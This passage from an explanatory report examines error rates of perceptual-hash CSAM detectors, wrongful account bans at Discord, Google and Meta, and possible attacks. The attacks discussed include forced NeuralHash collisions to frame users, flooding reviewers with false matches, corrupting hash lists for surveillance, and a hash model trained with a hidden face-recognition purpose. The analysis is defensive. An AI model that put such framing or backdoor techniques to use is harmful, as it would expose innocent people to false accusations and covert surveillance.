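If the claim refers to images, the claimed rate is far too low at both thresholds. At a threshold of 150, two of the 197,970 portraits had a false match, or about one in 99,000, which is roughly 500,000 times the claimed rate. At 175, about one portrait in 3,100 had a false match.

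| | If the claim refers to comparisons | If the claim refers to images |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed rate | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Rate on faces, threshold of 150 | 1 in 19.6 billion | 1 in 99,000 |
| Rate on faces, threshold of 175 | 1 in 612 million | 1 in 3,100 |
| False matches predicted by the claim for a billion uploads a day and 12.1 million listed hashes | about 242,000 a day | one every 50 days |

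The last row shows why the unit matters. If each upload is compared with 12.1 million listed hashes, a false-match rate of 1 in 50 billion comparisons means a false match for about one upload in 4,100. A large platform would then need a great deal of human review even if the claimed rate were correct.

The original wording suggests that the claimed error rate is per image, and on that reading the claim fails. The 2008 requirement refers to misclassifying "an image". In his testimony, Farid contrasted PhotoDNA with a Facebook system that could tell pictures of broccoli from pictures of marijuana with 91% accuracy. He mentioned a billion uploads a day and said that AI would have to improve by nine orders of magnitude. That accuracy is a rate per image, so the comparison makes sense only if PhotoDNA's rate is too.

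However, a rate per comparison would have been much easier to test than a rate per image. To show with 95% confidence that errors are rarer than 1 in 50 billion, a tester needs about 150 billion independent trials without an error. Testing a rate per image would therefore mean checking every match in 150 days of uploads, at a billion uploads a day. To test a rate per comparison, a tester could get enough pairs by hashing about 550,000 different pictures and comparing them all with one another. If the number did come from a test, that test probably counted comparisons, but Farid did not mention any test in his testimony.

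Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel interpreted the figure of 1 in 50 billion as a rate per image and concluded that the actual rates were many orders of magnitude higher, from 0.1% to more than 10%. The highest rates are estimates for sets of up to 100 million pictures, and they would be higher still for larger sets. The rate measured directly for PhotoDNA, at a threshold of 150, was 0.001% of portraits. This is still far above 1 in 50 billion, but the gap is much smaller than the extrapolated rates suggest.

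### From celebrity portraits to real uploads

Apple's tests are the strongest evidence against applying these rates to all uploads. In a security review of its scanning plan, Apple (2021) reported comparing 100 million photographs that were not CSAM with NeuralHashes of NCMEC's collection. It found three false matches, or about one in 33 million. It found none among about 500,000 pornographic images of adults, which might be expected to resemble CSAM more than ordinary photographs do.

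In the CelebA test, one pair of unblurred faces in 1.6 billion had the same NeuralHash. At that rate, Apple's photographs would have produced about 61,000 false matches against a list of one million hashes, and the adult images about 300. Apple did not publish the length of its list or enough detail for others to check its test, but the gap between these figures and its reported results is still large. Portraits of similar composition evidently collide far more often than a varied photo library collides with a CSAM list.

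Microsoft's figures also suggest that PhotoDNA's false match rate is lower in practice than the one in 1,600 calculated above for a threshold of 150 and 12.1 million hashes. According to the European Commission, Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM. At the calculated rate, it would have had about six million false matches, and would have had to discard more than 200 of them for every item it confirmed. This is only a rough check, because Microsoft may use a lower threshold or a shorter list, and not every item is an image.

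Tests on general photographs are also more reassuring. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. Unrelated photographs typically differed in about half of their NeuralHash or PDQ bits, as expected, and no more than five photographs shared any one hash. A simple hash based on colour did much worse, with three hashes each shared by more than 20,000 photographs. But 50 million random comparisons are too few to measure an error rate of one in billions, and they did not test PhotoDNA because it was not readily available.

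No false matches occurred among about 20 billion pairs of pictures without people, but the true rate could still be as high as one in 7 billion. NeuralHash had 12 false matches on faces and none on these pictures, a difference too large to be chance. For PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150, the difference was only one match to none, which does not show that faces are more prone to false matches.

Nobody outside the organisations that hold CSAM can yet say where its error rate falls between these extremes. Many abuse images contain faces, but few are likely to be framed like publicity photographs. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledged that CelebA is narrow in other ways too, with white people in more than 70% of its pictures. They thought real CSAM might produce somewhat lower error rates than the CelebA portraits.

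The results also depend on the researchers' choice of matching rule. Apple's published design appears to allow near matches, which would reduce missed copies but increase false matches. For PhotoDNA, the researchers reported results from the more favourable of the two distance formulas in the research literature. PhotoDNA did worse with the other formula, which adds up the differences without squaring them, at that formula's suggested threshold of 1,800.

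The test also counted only individual matches, whereas Apple planned to act on an account only after about 30 matches and a human review. The 12 collisions among portraits therefore do not refute Apple's promise of fewer than one wrongly flagged account in a trillion per year. Meta's reported error rate of 0.12% for 2024 cannot confirm the estimates for PhotoDNA either, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel considered the two consistent. Meta divided the number of decisions it reversed by the number of items it had acted on, which leaves out the far larger number of images that its software scanned and never flagged.

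## False accusations by systems in use

A false positive harms someone only when a platform acts on it, and platforms have made mistakes at different stages. In 2026, Discord banned more than 8,000 accounts over harmless images and kept them banned after its reviewers had cleared them. Google's staff looked at a father's medical photographs of his son and still closed the father's account. Meta has banned people for child sexual exploitation without telling them which post broke its rules. There is no evidence that anyone altered an image in any of these cases.

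### How Discord kept cleared users banned

Discord is a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users. In early July 2026, users complained of bans for posting chessboards, game textures and inventory screens from the video game Minecraft, as The Verge's *Discord accidentally banned over 8,000 people for posting grids* (2026) describes. Discord answered in a thread on the social network X, which donn (2026), in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, copied to a discussion site. By Discord's account, the bans happened as follows:

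1. Discord's software compared an upload with known harmful material and wrongly found it similar enough to flag.
2. The system should have paused the user's uploads until a member of the Trust & Safety team had looked at the image. A bug made it ban the account instead.
3. Staff reviewed the case and cleared the account.
4. The same bug stopped the system from lifting the ban, so the user stayed locked out.

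The reviewers correctly cleared these users, but the bug kept them banned, and a ban could last from May until July. Even without the bug, Discord would have restricted the users before anyone looked at their pictures, though only until the review was over. Discord would have found the problem much earlier if it had regularly counted the accounts that were still banned after reviewers cleared them. It admitted that it should have noticed sooner and said it was working on better safeguards.

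In its thread, Discord counted about 8,200 affected accounts from May until the week before the announcement, plus 200 over the weekend that followed. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes slightly different figures from Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's co-founder and chief technology officer. He attributed about 200 bans that weekend to "grid-like images" and about 8,000 more since May to "other benign images". The totals differ by 200, perhaps because of rounding. Either way, grids account for only about one ban in 40, although they dominated the headlines. Discord did not describe the other images.

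The ban also interrupted some users' work. The Chinese-language news report *AI版主出包！Discord坦承審核Bug，大量用戶因無害圖片遭誤封* (楊, 2026) mentions game developers and other professionals who rely on Discord, including a developer called JDBRYANT who reported a wrongful ban.

Discord said that it had unbanned everyone affected by the bug. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reported that users of X had disputed this in a correction called a community note. 楊 repeats the point but cites Windows Central for it, so it isn't independent evidence. Discord and the users who wrote the note could both be right. Discord's promise covered only this bug, and a user whom Discord had banned for another reason or failed to count might still have been locked out. Discord invited anyone with a remaining problem to reply to its thread. Only Discord can settle the matter, by comparing its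 list of cleared accounts with its list of active ones.

Discord had made a similar mistake before. According to TechIssuesToday, Discord permanently banned some users for violating its child-safety rules after they interacted with an announcement about the video game Marvel Rivals. Users worked out the connection themselves, and Discord lifted the bans of those who explained it to customer support. The company later apologised and gave affected users three months of its paid subscription. In 2026, Vishnevskiy apologised in his own post, but Discord's thread offered no compensation.

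### Why a chessboard might match

Discord's thread mentioned "known harmful material" but not CSAM. The connection with CSAM comes from users. Dellinger (2026) reported in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that one user said Discord had permanently suspended them for CSAM after they posted a Minecraft screenshot. The claim is plausible given how Discord has said it looks for CSAM, but it does not show that all 8,400 bans were for CSAM.

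The technical cause is also uncertain. donn's headline blamed a "neural hash collision", but Discord did not say which hash function made the matches. In the comments, donn linked to a Discord page and took it to mean that the company uses PhotoDNA, whose hashes do not come from a neural network. Another commenter pointed out that Discord also uses machine learning.

楊 reports that several users thought offenders had disguised abuse images with grid patterns and that this had made Discord's AI too sensitive to grids. This could happen to a classifier trained on disguised images, but it does not fit Discord's own explanation, since a hash matcher does not learn from attempts to evade it. A matcher can start flagging new kinds of picture if someone adds entries to its list or loosens its threshold.

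A simpler explanation involves no attempt at evasion. People who sell abuse videos often advertise them with a preview image, a grid of stills from the video. Wilson, head of software development at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), explains in *Getting to grips with grid images* that the perceptual hashes of these grids sometimes match pictures of simple repeating patterns. The IWF is a British organisation that finds abuse images and supplies their hashes to technology companies. It found that such collisions are more likely when the grid has at least seven rows and seven columns, and a chessboard has eight of each.

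Shrinking probably contributes to the problem. Reducing a grid of 49 stills to a small picture blurs each still, but the regular layout can remain. The hash may then depend more on the layout than on the abuse, much as the toy hash gave a faint pattern and a bold one the same fingerprint.

Wilson writes that most companies using the IWF's data leave out the hashes of grids for this reason. As a result, they miss material, and grids have at times made up as much as 40% of the images the IWF processes in reports. The IWF therefore wrote software that cuts a grid into its separate stills so each can have its own hash. In tests, the software was 95% effective and wrongly treated 0.2% of images as grids, but it was too slow for other companies to use in real time.

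If Discord's list contained hashes of preview grids, that could explain the flagged chessboards and Minecraft inventories. Discord has not confirmed this, and it would explain only the 200 or so grid-like images, not the other 8,000.

### Google and the medical photographs

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen and took photographs to track the problem. *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (Hill, 2022) calls him Mark. His wife arranged a video consultation for the next morning, and a nurse asked the couple to send photographs for the doctor to review beforehand. Google's software flagged Mark's pictures as possible CSAM. The pictures were new, so a classifier must have flagged them.

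The photograph did show a child's genitals, unlike a picture of a chessboard. The software flagged it wrongly because its purpose could be learned only from the conversation with the nurse. A person could easily make the same mistake, and Google's staff apparently did. According to the digital rights group EFF, they examined the flagged photograph and then all of Mark's pictures of family and friends, but Google did not reverse its decision.

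That December, Mark learned from a letter that the San Francisco police had investigated him. The letter came with copies of search warrants for Google and his internet provider. According to Hill's article, the investigator had asked Google for Mark's searches, location history and messages, and every document, photograph and video he had stored with the company.

The police investigated Mark and concluded that there had been "no crime committed". Police in Houston also cleared a second father whom Google had flagged. Google's penalty against Mark did not require proof of a crime. He sent the company evidence that he had been cleared, but EFF reports that it refused to hear his appeal, restore his account or help him recover his data, even after The New York Times had asked about the case. A Google spokeswoman told Hill that the company stood by its decisions.

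Google also penalised parents for videos that their children had made. A mother in Colorado lost her account after her nine-year-old son used her old smartphone to upload a short YouTube video of himself dancing naked. The boy had not told her, so she needed weeks to find out what had happened, and four months to get her account back, according to *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023). The NZ Herald reported that Jennifer Watkins, in Australia, lost access to all her Google accounts over a YouTube video made by one of her seven-year-old twins. The boys had been using a tablet logged in to her account. In cases like these, the software may well have recognised nudity correctly, and the mistake was to hold the account's owner responsible for what a child had uploaded.

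At the end of 2022, Google began letting people who appealed such bans give more context, as Hill reported in *Google changes its appeals process for accounts flagged as containing CSAM* (2022). That would have given Mark a formal way to explain the medical consultation. But Google still removes and reports material it considers exploitative, so the explanation may come after Google has sent a report.

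### Meta's unexplained bans

In mid-2025, many Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta, which owns both, had wrongly banned them, often for child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* says that more than 500 people contacted the broadcaster. Meta acknowledged a problem with bans of Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram.

Meta did not tell these users which post had broken its rules, so what triggered a ban is usually unknown. Lucia, a 21-year-old in Texas whose name the BBC changed, wondered whether the software had misjudged a friend's age in a photograph of the two of them in bikini tops. Meta also removes accounts for sexualised comments about children, so a ban under its child-exploitation policy does not show that an image detector made a mistake.

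Human review did not reliably correct the errors. Ryan, a former teacher in London whose name the BBC also changed, lost his Instagram account in May 2025 and spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked his case in June and concluded that he had broken the rules. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and told him that he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about this, the company banned him from both Instagram and Facebook. He regained access to Facebook two days later, but not to Instagram. He told the BBC that he felt isolated and feared a visit from the police.

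A ban can also extend to a person's other accounts and to their relatives' accounts. David, from Aberdeen, appealed on the day Instagram suspended him and then permanently lost his Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts, according to a BBC report quoted in *Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules* (Muffett, 2025). A Maryland mother said that Meta had flagged her teenage daughter's account for sexually exploiting a minor. By morning the family's linked accounts were gone, along with years of photographs and messages. She found no appeal button, according to Hoodline's *Maryland Users Say Meta AI Wrongly Disabled Instagram Accounts* (2026).

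In another case, Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). If the hackers posted real abuse images, Meta's detector classified them correctly but the company punished the wrong person. Rodney sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing helped until The New York Times intervened.

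### Appeals in practice

Press attention often worked faster than an appeal. Meta restored Lucia's account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with its press office. An earlier BBC report, reposted by The Announcer GH, describes three people who were permanently banned but regained their accounts soon after journalists heard about their cases. Such a reversal does not prove that the ban was wrong, since a company may want to avoid bad publicity. In Ryan's case, though, Instagram had admitted the mistake before the BBC contacted Meta.

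The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, heard similar complaints when it examined the first permanent account ban it reviewed. Meta had imposed that ban for threats of violence against a journalist, and the board upheld it. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the board says it received more than 750 public comments. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation although they had never posted anything related to it. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments.

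The board called many of these experiences anecdotal, and some people who complain presumably deserved their bans. But people have continued to complain that Meta rejects appeals quickly. InternetUA's *Meta заблокувала жінці Facebook та Instagram із 20 роками цифрових спогадів* (2026) describes a woman who lost 20 years of photographs, posts and contacts and said that Meta had closed her appeal within minutes. Meta did not tell her which rule she had broken, so there is no evidence that her ban involved child exploitation.

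For most offences, Meta issues warnings and restrictions before it disables an account. For posting child sexual exploitation content, it may disable an account after a single violation, so one false positive can lead to the loss of an account. The Oversight Board argued that an appeal is not effective if the same automated process reviews the same information again. It wanted users to be able to explain themselves in writing and to keep access to Meta's reasons after losing their accounts. It also wanted human review to take priority over automated review in borderline cases. The Board offered these as guiding principles, not formal recommendations, because the case was a pilot.

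In March 2026, Meta said it would rely more on AI to decide which accounts break its rules and to handle appeals. According to Constantin, a Meta spokesman told The New York Times that the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Even if the new tools do make fewer mistakes, wrongly banned users still need an appeal that can reverse the ban.

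### What individual cases can and cannot establish

Case reports are useful for showing how an error leads to harm. By Discord's account, no reviewer decided that a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban, a decision Windows Central found hard to imagine. Without Discord's explanation, outsiders might have assumed that its reviewers had failed to recognise a chessboard. In Mark's case, by contrast, people had already looked at his photographs, so adding a human reviewer would not have helped him.

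The reports contain much less information about how often such errors happen. Jon Callas, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, thought there might be more cases like Mark's than had been published, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over suspected abuse material in 2021, but two publicised mistakes do not show how many of those bans were wrong. Parents may also avoid the press to protect their children's privacy. A petition against wrongful bans by Meta had gathered more than 60,000 signatures by July 2026, but people could sign it without having been banned.

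Discord's figures are better because the company counted the accounts itself, but they cover only the people affected by one bug. They leave out users whose uploads Discord paused and then correctly restored, and any users its reviewers wrongly judged guilty. The later section on missed and mistaken detections covers error rates across whole systems.

These reports also usually cannot establish whether someone tampered with an image. Vishnevskiy's description of a "benign image" would fit an imperceptibly altered photograph as well as an untouched one. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the exact file the user uploaded, since a screenshot or recompressed copy could lose the edit. The investigator would also want an earlier version of the picture, the list entry it matched and the detector's settings. Meta's users often did not know which post was involved, so they could not check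 it for tampering.

Accident is still the better explanation for Discord's grids. Different users posted ordinary pictures from different sources, and the IWF had already found that simple patterns can collide with preview grids. To produce the same result, an attacker would have had to alter many unrelated pictures for no obvious benefit.

### Attacks with real abuse images

People have deliberately used a platform's CSAM rules against others, but with real abuse material. 404 Media's *Criminals Are Weaponizing Child Abuse Imagery to Ban Discord Servers* reported that members of Discord servers (group chats) devoted to hacking and fraud uploaded child abuse images to rivals' servers so that Discord would shut those servers down. Underground vendors had already sold services for years that get other people banned from sites such as Instagram.

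This attack works with unedited images of real abuse, so a detector is right to flag the upload and a moderator is right to confirm that it shows abuse. The platform makes a mistake if it then holds the server's owner or other members responsible. Better hash functions would not prevent that mistake. The platform has to find out who uploaded the image and whether the owner tolerated it.

Innocent members may suffer as well. One commenter on donn's post said they belonged to a server that Discord had penalised over CSAM. They said they had rarely looked at the server but still had their account restricted for a year. Members also face a legal risk, since 404 Media notes that even downloading such an image accidentally could be a crime.

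Another commenter recalled a picture that looked innocuous but was a frame from an abuse video. Discord reportedly banned people who shared it without knowing its origin and rejected their appeals with vague form replies, so those users would have been unable to tell a correct match from a false one.

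## What a deliberate framing attack would require

There is no documented case of someone framing another person with an invisibly altered picture, so warnings about it describe what experts think could happen. After forcing matches in NeuralHash, Struppek and colleagues concluded that attacks could range "from hiding abusive material to framing innocent users". In *Rebuilding Trust* (2024), the Internet Society recommends rejecting on-device scanning and lists attacks on alerts and manipulation of abuse-image databases among its risks.

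Such warnings usually concern one weak point. To frame someone, an attacker needs all of these conditions to hold for the same pictures:

1. The attacker knows a hash on the list, or can fool the platform's classifier.
2. The edit still works after apps and services have processed the picture.
3. The picture gets into the victim's account.
4. The account collects enough matches for the platform to act.
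5. Every later check fails.

Apple's 2021 system never ran on customers' photographs, but it is the best example for testing these conditions because the company published the design and its own analysis of how people might attack it.

### How Apple's plan would have worked

Apple meant to scan only photographs on their way to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage:

1. The phone would compute a photograph's NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted list of CSAM hashes built into the operating system.
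2. It would upload an encrypted record of the result, called a safety voucher, with the photograph. The encryption hid the result from the phone itself.
3. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple's servers could open the vouchers for those matches. Each contained a low-resolution copy of the photograph.
4. The servers would check the copies against the CSAM database with a second, independent hash function.
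5. If that also indicated CSAM, an Apple employee would look at the copies. Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC only if the employee confirmed the finding.

Below the threshold, Apple could not even count an account's matches, because phones would mix in dummy vouchers.

### A known target and a durable edit

The laboratory attacks assumed that the attacker already had a target hash, which Apple's plan would have made hard to find. An attacker could have edited a picture until it had a chosen NeuralHash, but could not have used a phone to learn whether that hash was on the list. *Outside Looking In* (2022) warns that on-device scanning puts the full list on every device, where a malicious user might discover it. This is a reasonable concern for simpler designs, but Apple's encryption was meant to prevent it.

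Keeping the list secret still does not fully prevent an attack. Struppek and colleagues pointed out that governments might have access to the list, and that a large enough private collection of abuse images would probably overlap with it. Anyone with such a collection is already committing a serious crime and could more simply incriminate someone with the real images, as attackers have done to Discord servers.

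An attacker targeting a classifier would not need a listed hash. But Apple's plan had no CSAM classifier, and attacks on other platforms' secret classifiers remain unproven.

The edit must then survive any resizing or recompression by apps before the picture reaches the victim's library, because under Apple's plan the phone would have hashed the copy stored there. Struppek and colleagues thought sturdier edits were possible, but their success rate of about 91% does not measure how many pictures would still match on someone else's phone.

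### Getting the pictures into an account

Getting the image onto the target's device is probably the easiest condition to meet. Abelson and colleagues noted that harassers already send CSAM to journalists and then alert the authorities. In the 2024 journal version of *Bugs in our Pockets*, they added that some messaging apps save incoming pictures to the phone's photo library by default, so a picture can end up there without the owner choosing to save it. They also warned that malware could plant files.

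All of this applies to real abuse images too. With an altered harmless picture, though, the victim sees nothing alarming and has no reason to delete it. A competent reviewer who opened the picture would see that it was harmless, so a forgery would work best on a platform that acts before anyone reviews the picture.

Apple's threshold would have required about 30 successful forgeries in one account. This safeguard is unusual, since other platforms may act on a single match.

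### The "one in one trillion" claim

Apple said it would always set the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in one trillion. Its test had found about one false match per 33 million photographs, but to be cautious it assumed a rate of one in a million. That is a safety margin of about 33-fold, though Apple described it as two orders of magnitude.

The claim can be checked with a standard approximation. If a library has n photographs and each has an independent chance p of a false match, the expected number of false matches is λ = np. The chance of at least t false matches is approximately

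e^(−λ) × (λ^t/t! + λ^(t+1)/(t+1)! + …).

With a threshold of 30, this gives:

| Photographs in the library | Assumed error rate per photograph | Expected false matches | Chance of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 | about 1 in 7 × 10³² |
| 5.7 million | 1 in 1 million | 5.7 | about 1 in 1.4 trillion |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | about 1 in 4 million |

At Apple's assumed error rate, a threshold of 30 is high enough to meet its promise even for a library of 5.7 million photographs. Apple deliberately assumed that every library was larger than the largest real one. The last row uses an invented error rate to show how much the result depends on the rate Apple assumed.

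The assumption that false matches are independent is the weaker one. People often take many similar photographs in a row, and if NeuralHash falsely matched one, it might well falsely match the others. Thirty near-identical pictures could produce 30 matches from one mistake. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* also objected that outsiders knew almost nothing about Apple's test photographs, and that NeuralHash might not work equally well on all kinds of image. In the later tests on celebrity portraits, faces collided far more often than pictures without people, which supports the second objection. Apple's figure is plausible for a varied library, but the company's published test could not establish that it holds for every account.

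The calculation covers only accidental matches. An attacker who can force matches raises the chance for each picture from one in a million to almost certain. The threshold then protects the victim only by requiring the attacker to place more pictures.

### The published collisions and Apple's reply

Outsiders quickly showed that NeuralHash was vulnerable to this kind of attack. Abelson and colleagues report that, within about two weeks, people had reverse-engineered the version already on iPhones. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous users had produced several forced collisions and released a tool for making more.

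Apple answered that it had designed the system with collisions in mind. According to Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*, it told reporters that the algorithm was not supposed to be secret and that a second, non-public algorithm on its servers would check the results. The second hash is meant to reject harmless images that someone has altered to match under NeuralHash, according to Apple's security review.

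Vice interviewed three experts, who disagreed about how much the collisions mattered. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considered the demonstration valid and expected the final version to have collisions too. Ryan Duff, an iPhone security researcher, thought a user's own pictures were extremely unlikely to match by accident, but warned that somebody might send the user a picture that matched. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute thought attackers could only annoy Apple's reviewers with "garbage images" until Apple learned to filter them out.

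These views are compatible because Green and Duff were discussing whether someone could make a false match, while Weaver was discussing what would happen to it afterwards. The collisions showed that NeuralHash alone could not protect an innocent user, but they did not test the second hash or the reviewers.

### What the later checks could stop

Apple's safeguards would have worked differently against different threats:

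| Safeguard | Accidental matches | Altered harmless pictures | Harmless image on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 matches per account | very effective if errors are independent | attacker must place more pictures | protects people with few matching pictures |
| Second hash | should reject most | must be fooled too, without being available for testing | may not help if its own list contains the same image |
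| Human review | clears plainly harmless pictures | clears plainly harmless pictures | clears them unless someone coerces the reviewers |
| Entries only from organisations in two countries | no effect | no effect | keeps the image off unless both lists contain it |

Human review is the strongest protection against framing because it does not depend on the hash. Apple's reviewers would have checked only whether the pictures were CSAM. If the pictures were not, the reviewers would have taken no action against the account and sent the case to Apple's engineers.

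Human review can still fail. Google's staff misjudged a father's medical photographs, and Discord kept users banned after its reviewers cleared them. These failures suggest an altered picture would be most dangerous if the original was already hard to judge, or if the platform punished people before reviewing their cases.

Two British security officials, Levy and Robinson (2022), also defended the layered approach in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms*. They argued that several independent checks come before a referral, and said they knew of no real-world attacks of this kind. Their argument is strong for platforms that make those checks but weaker for those that send hash matches to NCMEC without opening the files, as some companies have done.

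Abelson and colleagues were not satisfied with Apple's checks, but their main criticism was that governments could press Apple to search for other material or lower the threshold. That is a reason to distrust whoever controls the system in the future, but it does not show that an outsider could defeat all the checks as designed.

### Whether scanning on phones helps attackers

*Bugs in our Pockets* accepts that attackers can already try to frame people through scanners on company servers, but argues that moving the scanner to the phone makes this easier. A company can keep a server's software private, limit how often anyone queries it and watch for suspicious queries. Once part of the software is on a phone, anyone who extracts it can study it and run as many experiments as they like. Regular updates also give criminals or hostile governments another way to tamper with the scanner, and a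 flaw could affect every phone that runs it.

The rapid extraction of NeuralHash supports the first part of this argument. But outsiders also obtained and eventually reconstructed PhotoDNA, which platforms normally run on their own servers, so keeping a detector off people's phones delays attackers but does not guarantee secrecy.

Apple saw some advantages in letting security researchers inspect the code on the phone and confirm that everyone had the same version and the same list. It also hid the result of each comparison and the second hash function from attackers. Abelson and colleagues warned that attacks are easier when the scanner's results are available on the phone, and Apple's design largely avoided that problem. But its defence against forged matches relied partly on a secret algorithm that could leak.

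The harm also depends on who learns that a picture triggered the detector. Apple announced a separate feature in 2021 that used a classifier on the phone to warn children about nude pictures in messages. Its security review considered what would happen if someone sent a child an altered picture that triggered the warning. The child would see a harmless picture after dismissing the warnings. For some children under 13, Apple's software would also notify the parents, who could check the picture on the child's phone. Neither Apple nor the police would receive a report.

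Some critics have compared on-device scanning to spyware that gives attackers access to the phone. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* called this "completely false and misleading" and said the two had no technical connection. Comparing hashes does not by itself let anyone into a phone, but scanning software can contain bugs, as China's Green Dam did. The Chinese government required this program on new computers from 2009 and advertised it as a pornography filter. According to Abelson and colleagues, it also reported political keywords, and a bug let any website a user visited take over the computer. They considered similar takeovers much less likely with Apple's design, which did not give the scanner unrestricted access to the phone.

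In *Chat Control or Child Protection?*, Anderson (2022) welcomed Levy and Robinson's paper for widening the debate, but placed it in the context of British and European proposals that he believed would let authorities undermine encryption. Anderson also co-wrote *Bugs in our Pockets*. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who would control the scanner later, and better hash functions cannot settle that.

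### Why Apple withdrew the plan

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, about a month after announcing it. It cancelled the scanning tool in December 2022 and said that companies could protect children without "combing through personal data", according to Gizmodo's *Apple Officially Cancels Its Plans to Scan iCloud Photo*.

A letter from academics later claimed that Apple had withdrawn the system in less than two weeks, partly because people had already "hijacked and manipulated" it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection called this speculation about Apple's motives, and the dates also do not fit the claim. However, Abelson and colleagues linked Apple's delay of the system to the published attacks on NeuralHash, and praised Apple for delaying.

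Apple explained its decision more fully in a letter in August 2023, after the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, asked it to revive the plan. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023) quotes Apple's conclusion that it could not implement scanning without endangering users' security and privacy. Apple (2023) argued that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit and could lead governments to demand searches for political or religious material.

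In its letter, Apple also cited evidence from other platforms that innocent people had become victims after sharing normal pictures of their babies. Two years earlier, it had expected its threshold and reviewers to prevent such mistakes. The withdrawal shows that Apple no longer thought its safeguards were enough to justify the wider risks, but it is not evidence that framing would have worked, because the letter does not mention forged hashes.

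### Flooding the reviewers

An attacker may want to overwhelm the platform rather than frame a particular person. Abelson and colleagues note that false alarms are a standard way to disable alarm systems. They suggest that protesters might flood a CSAM detector with false alarms, and so might people who distribute abuse images and want reviewers to be too busy to notice the real images.

Flooding requires fewer conditions than framing. The attackers still need pictures that match, but they can upload them to their own accounts, and the pictures can look strange because no victim has to overlook them. Human review does not defeat the attack, since even correctly clearing a picture takes some of the reviewer's time.

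Suppose a platform's reviewers can check 1,200 files a day and normally receive 1,000. If attackers add 1,000 forged matches a day, the backlog grows by 800 files daily and reaches 24,000 after 30 days. If the team handles files in order, a new report about a child in danger then waits 20 days, even though no innocent user has lost an account.

Apple's plan had some protection against this, because no picture would have reached a reviewer until an account had about 30 matches, and the second hash should have removed most forgeries first. Dwyer of Roboflow named flooding as the main danger of the NeuralHash collisions but thought a second model would probably make it manageable for Apple. Weaver expected a filter to solve the problem. Filters work less well when the forgeries differ from one another.

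Levy and Robinson also recognised the risk of swamping moderators. A platform under that pressure might review fewer files, which could let abuse go undetected, or act on matches without review. Acting without review would remove the check that best protects people from framing.

### A corrupted or repurposed list

An attacker who can corrupt the list does not need to alter the victim's pictures. The attacker could be an insider, a government or someone who deceives the organisation that maintains the list.

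Apple could not inspect the source images, so it assumed in its security review that harmless images might get onto the list by mistake or through coercion. It planned to use only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had submitted independently. It also planned to publish a fingerprint of the list, which users could compare with the fingerprint on their phones, and to let outside auditors confirm that it had combined the organisations' lists correctly.

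These measures would have made it harder for Apple or a single government to change the list secretly. But Abelson and colleagues asked what Apple would do if two allied governments, such as those of Russia and Belarus, submitted the same entries. They also doubted that Apple would always resist pressure, noting that it had moved Chinese users' iCloud data to a state-owned company's data centres and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Even if an audit succeeded, the auditors would have to trust the organisations about what the original images showed.

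Apple anticipated this objection and said that a corrupted list would not be enough to get anyone reported, because its reviewers would still reject pictures that were not CSAM. This is a good defence against false accusations but offers less protection against surveillance, since a government that controlled the reviewers might want to identify people who owned a particular political picture. *Outside Looking In* cites some evidence that actors in China may already use on-device scanning to censor speech.

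Hooda and colleagues tested whether a corrupted list could reveal photographs of a chosen place. They used 100,000 animal pictures in place of an abuse-image list and, for each of six locations, added entries equal to 5% of the list. In the two rooms they could photograph beforehand, the system flagged 72% of later photographs when it used NeuralHash and 43% when it used PDQ. Changes in lighting or furniture reduced the success rate.

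Their thresholds were very loose. They counted PDQ hashes as matching even if they differed in up to 83 of 256 bits, whereas Meta recommends a limit of 31. They also assumed that the system would reveal every matching photograph. Apple's planned system would have revealed none of a visitor's photographs if only a few matched.

However, the 5% share may make the attack sound harder than it is, because the number of added entries matters most. The 5,000 entries in this experiment would be only 0.04% of a list as long as NCMEC's, although a list that long would need a stricter threshold. Tightening NeuralHash enough to prevent the surveillance would have cut its detection of edited copies of listed images from 40% to 2%.

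The supplier of the hash function could also hide a second purpose in it. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, trained a function that recognised copies of images and also one chosen person's face. It did not work as a general face-recognition system, which would help conceal the second purpose. Adding a single illegal-looking image to the database was enough to activate the face recognition, so a person checking new entries by eye might see no reason to reject that image.

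## What missed and mistaken detections cost

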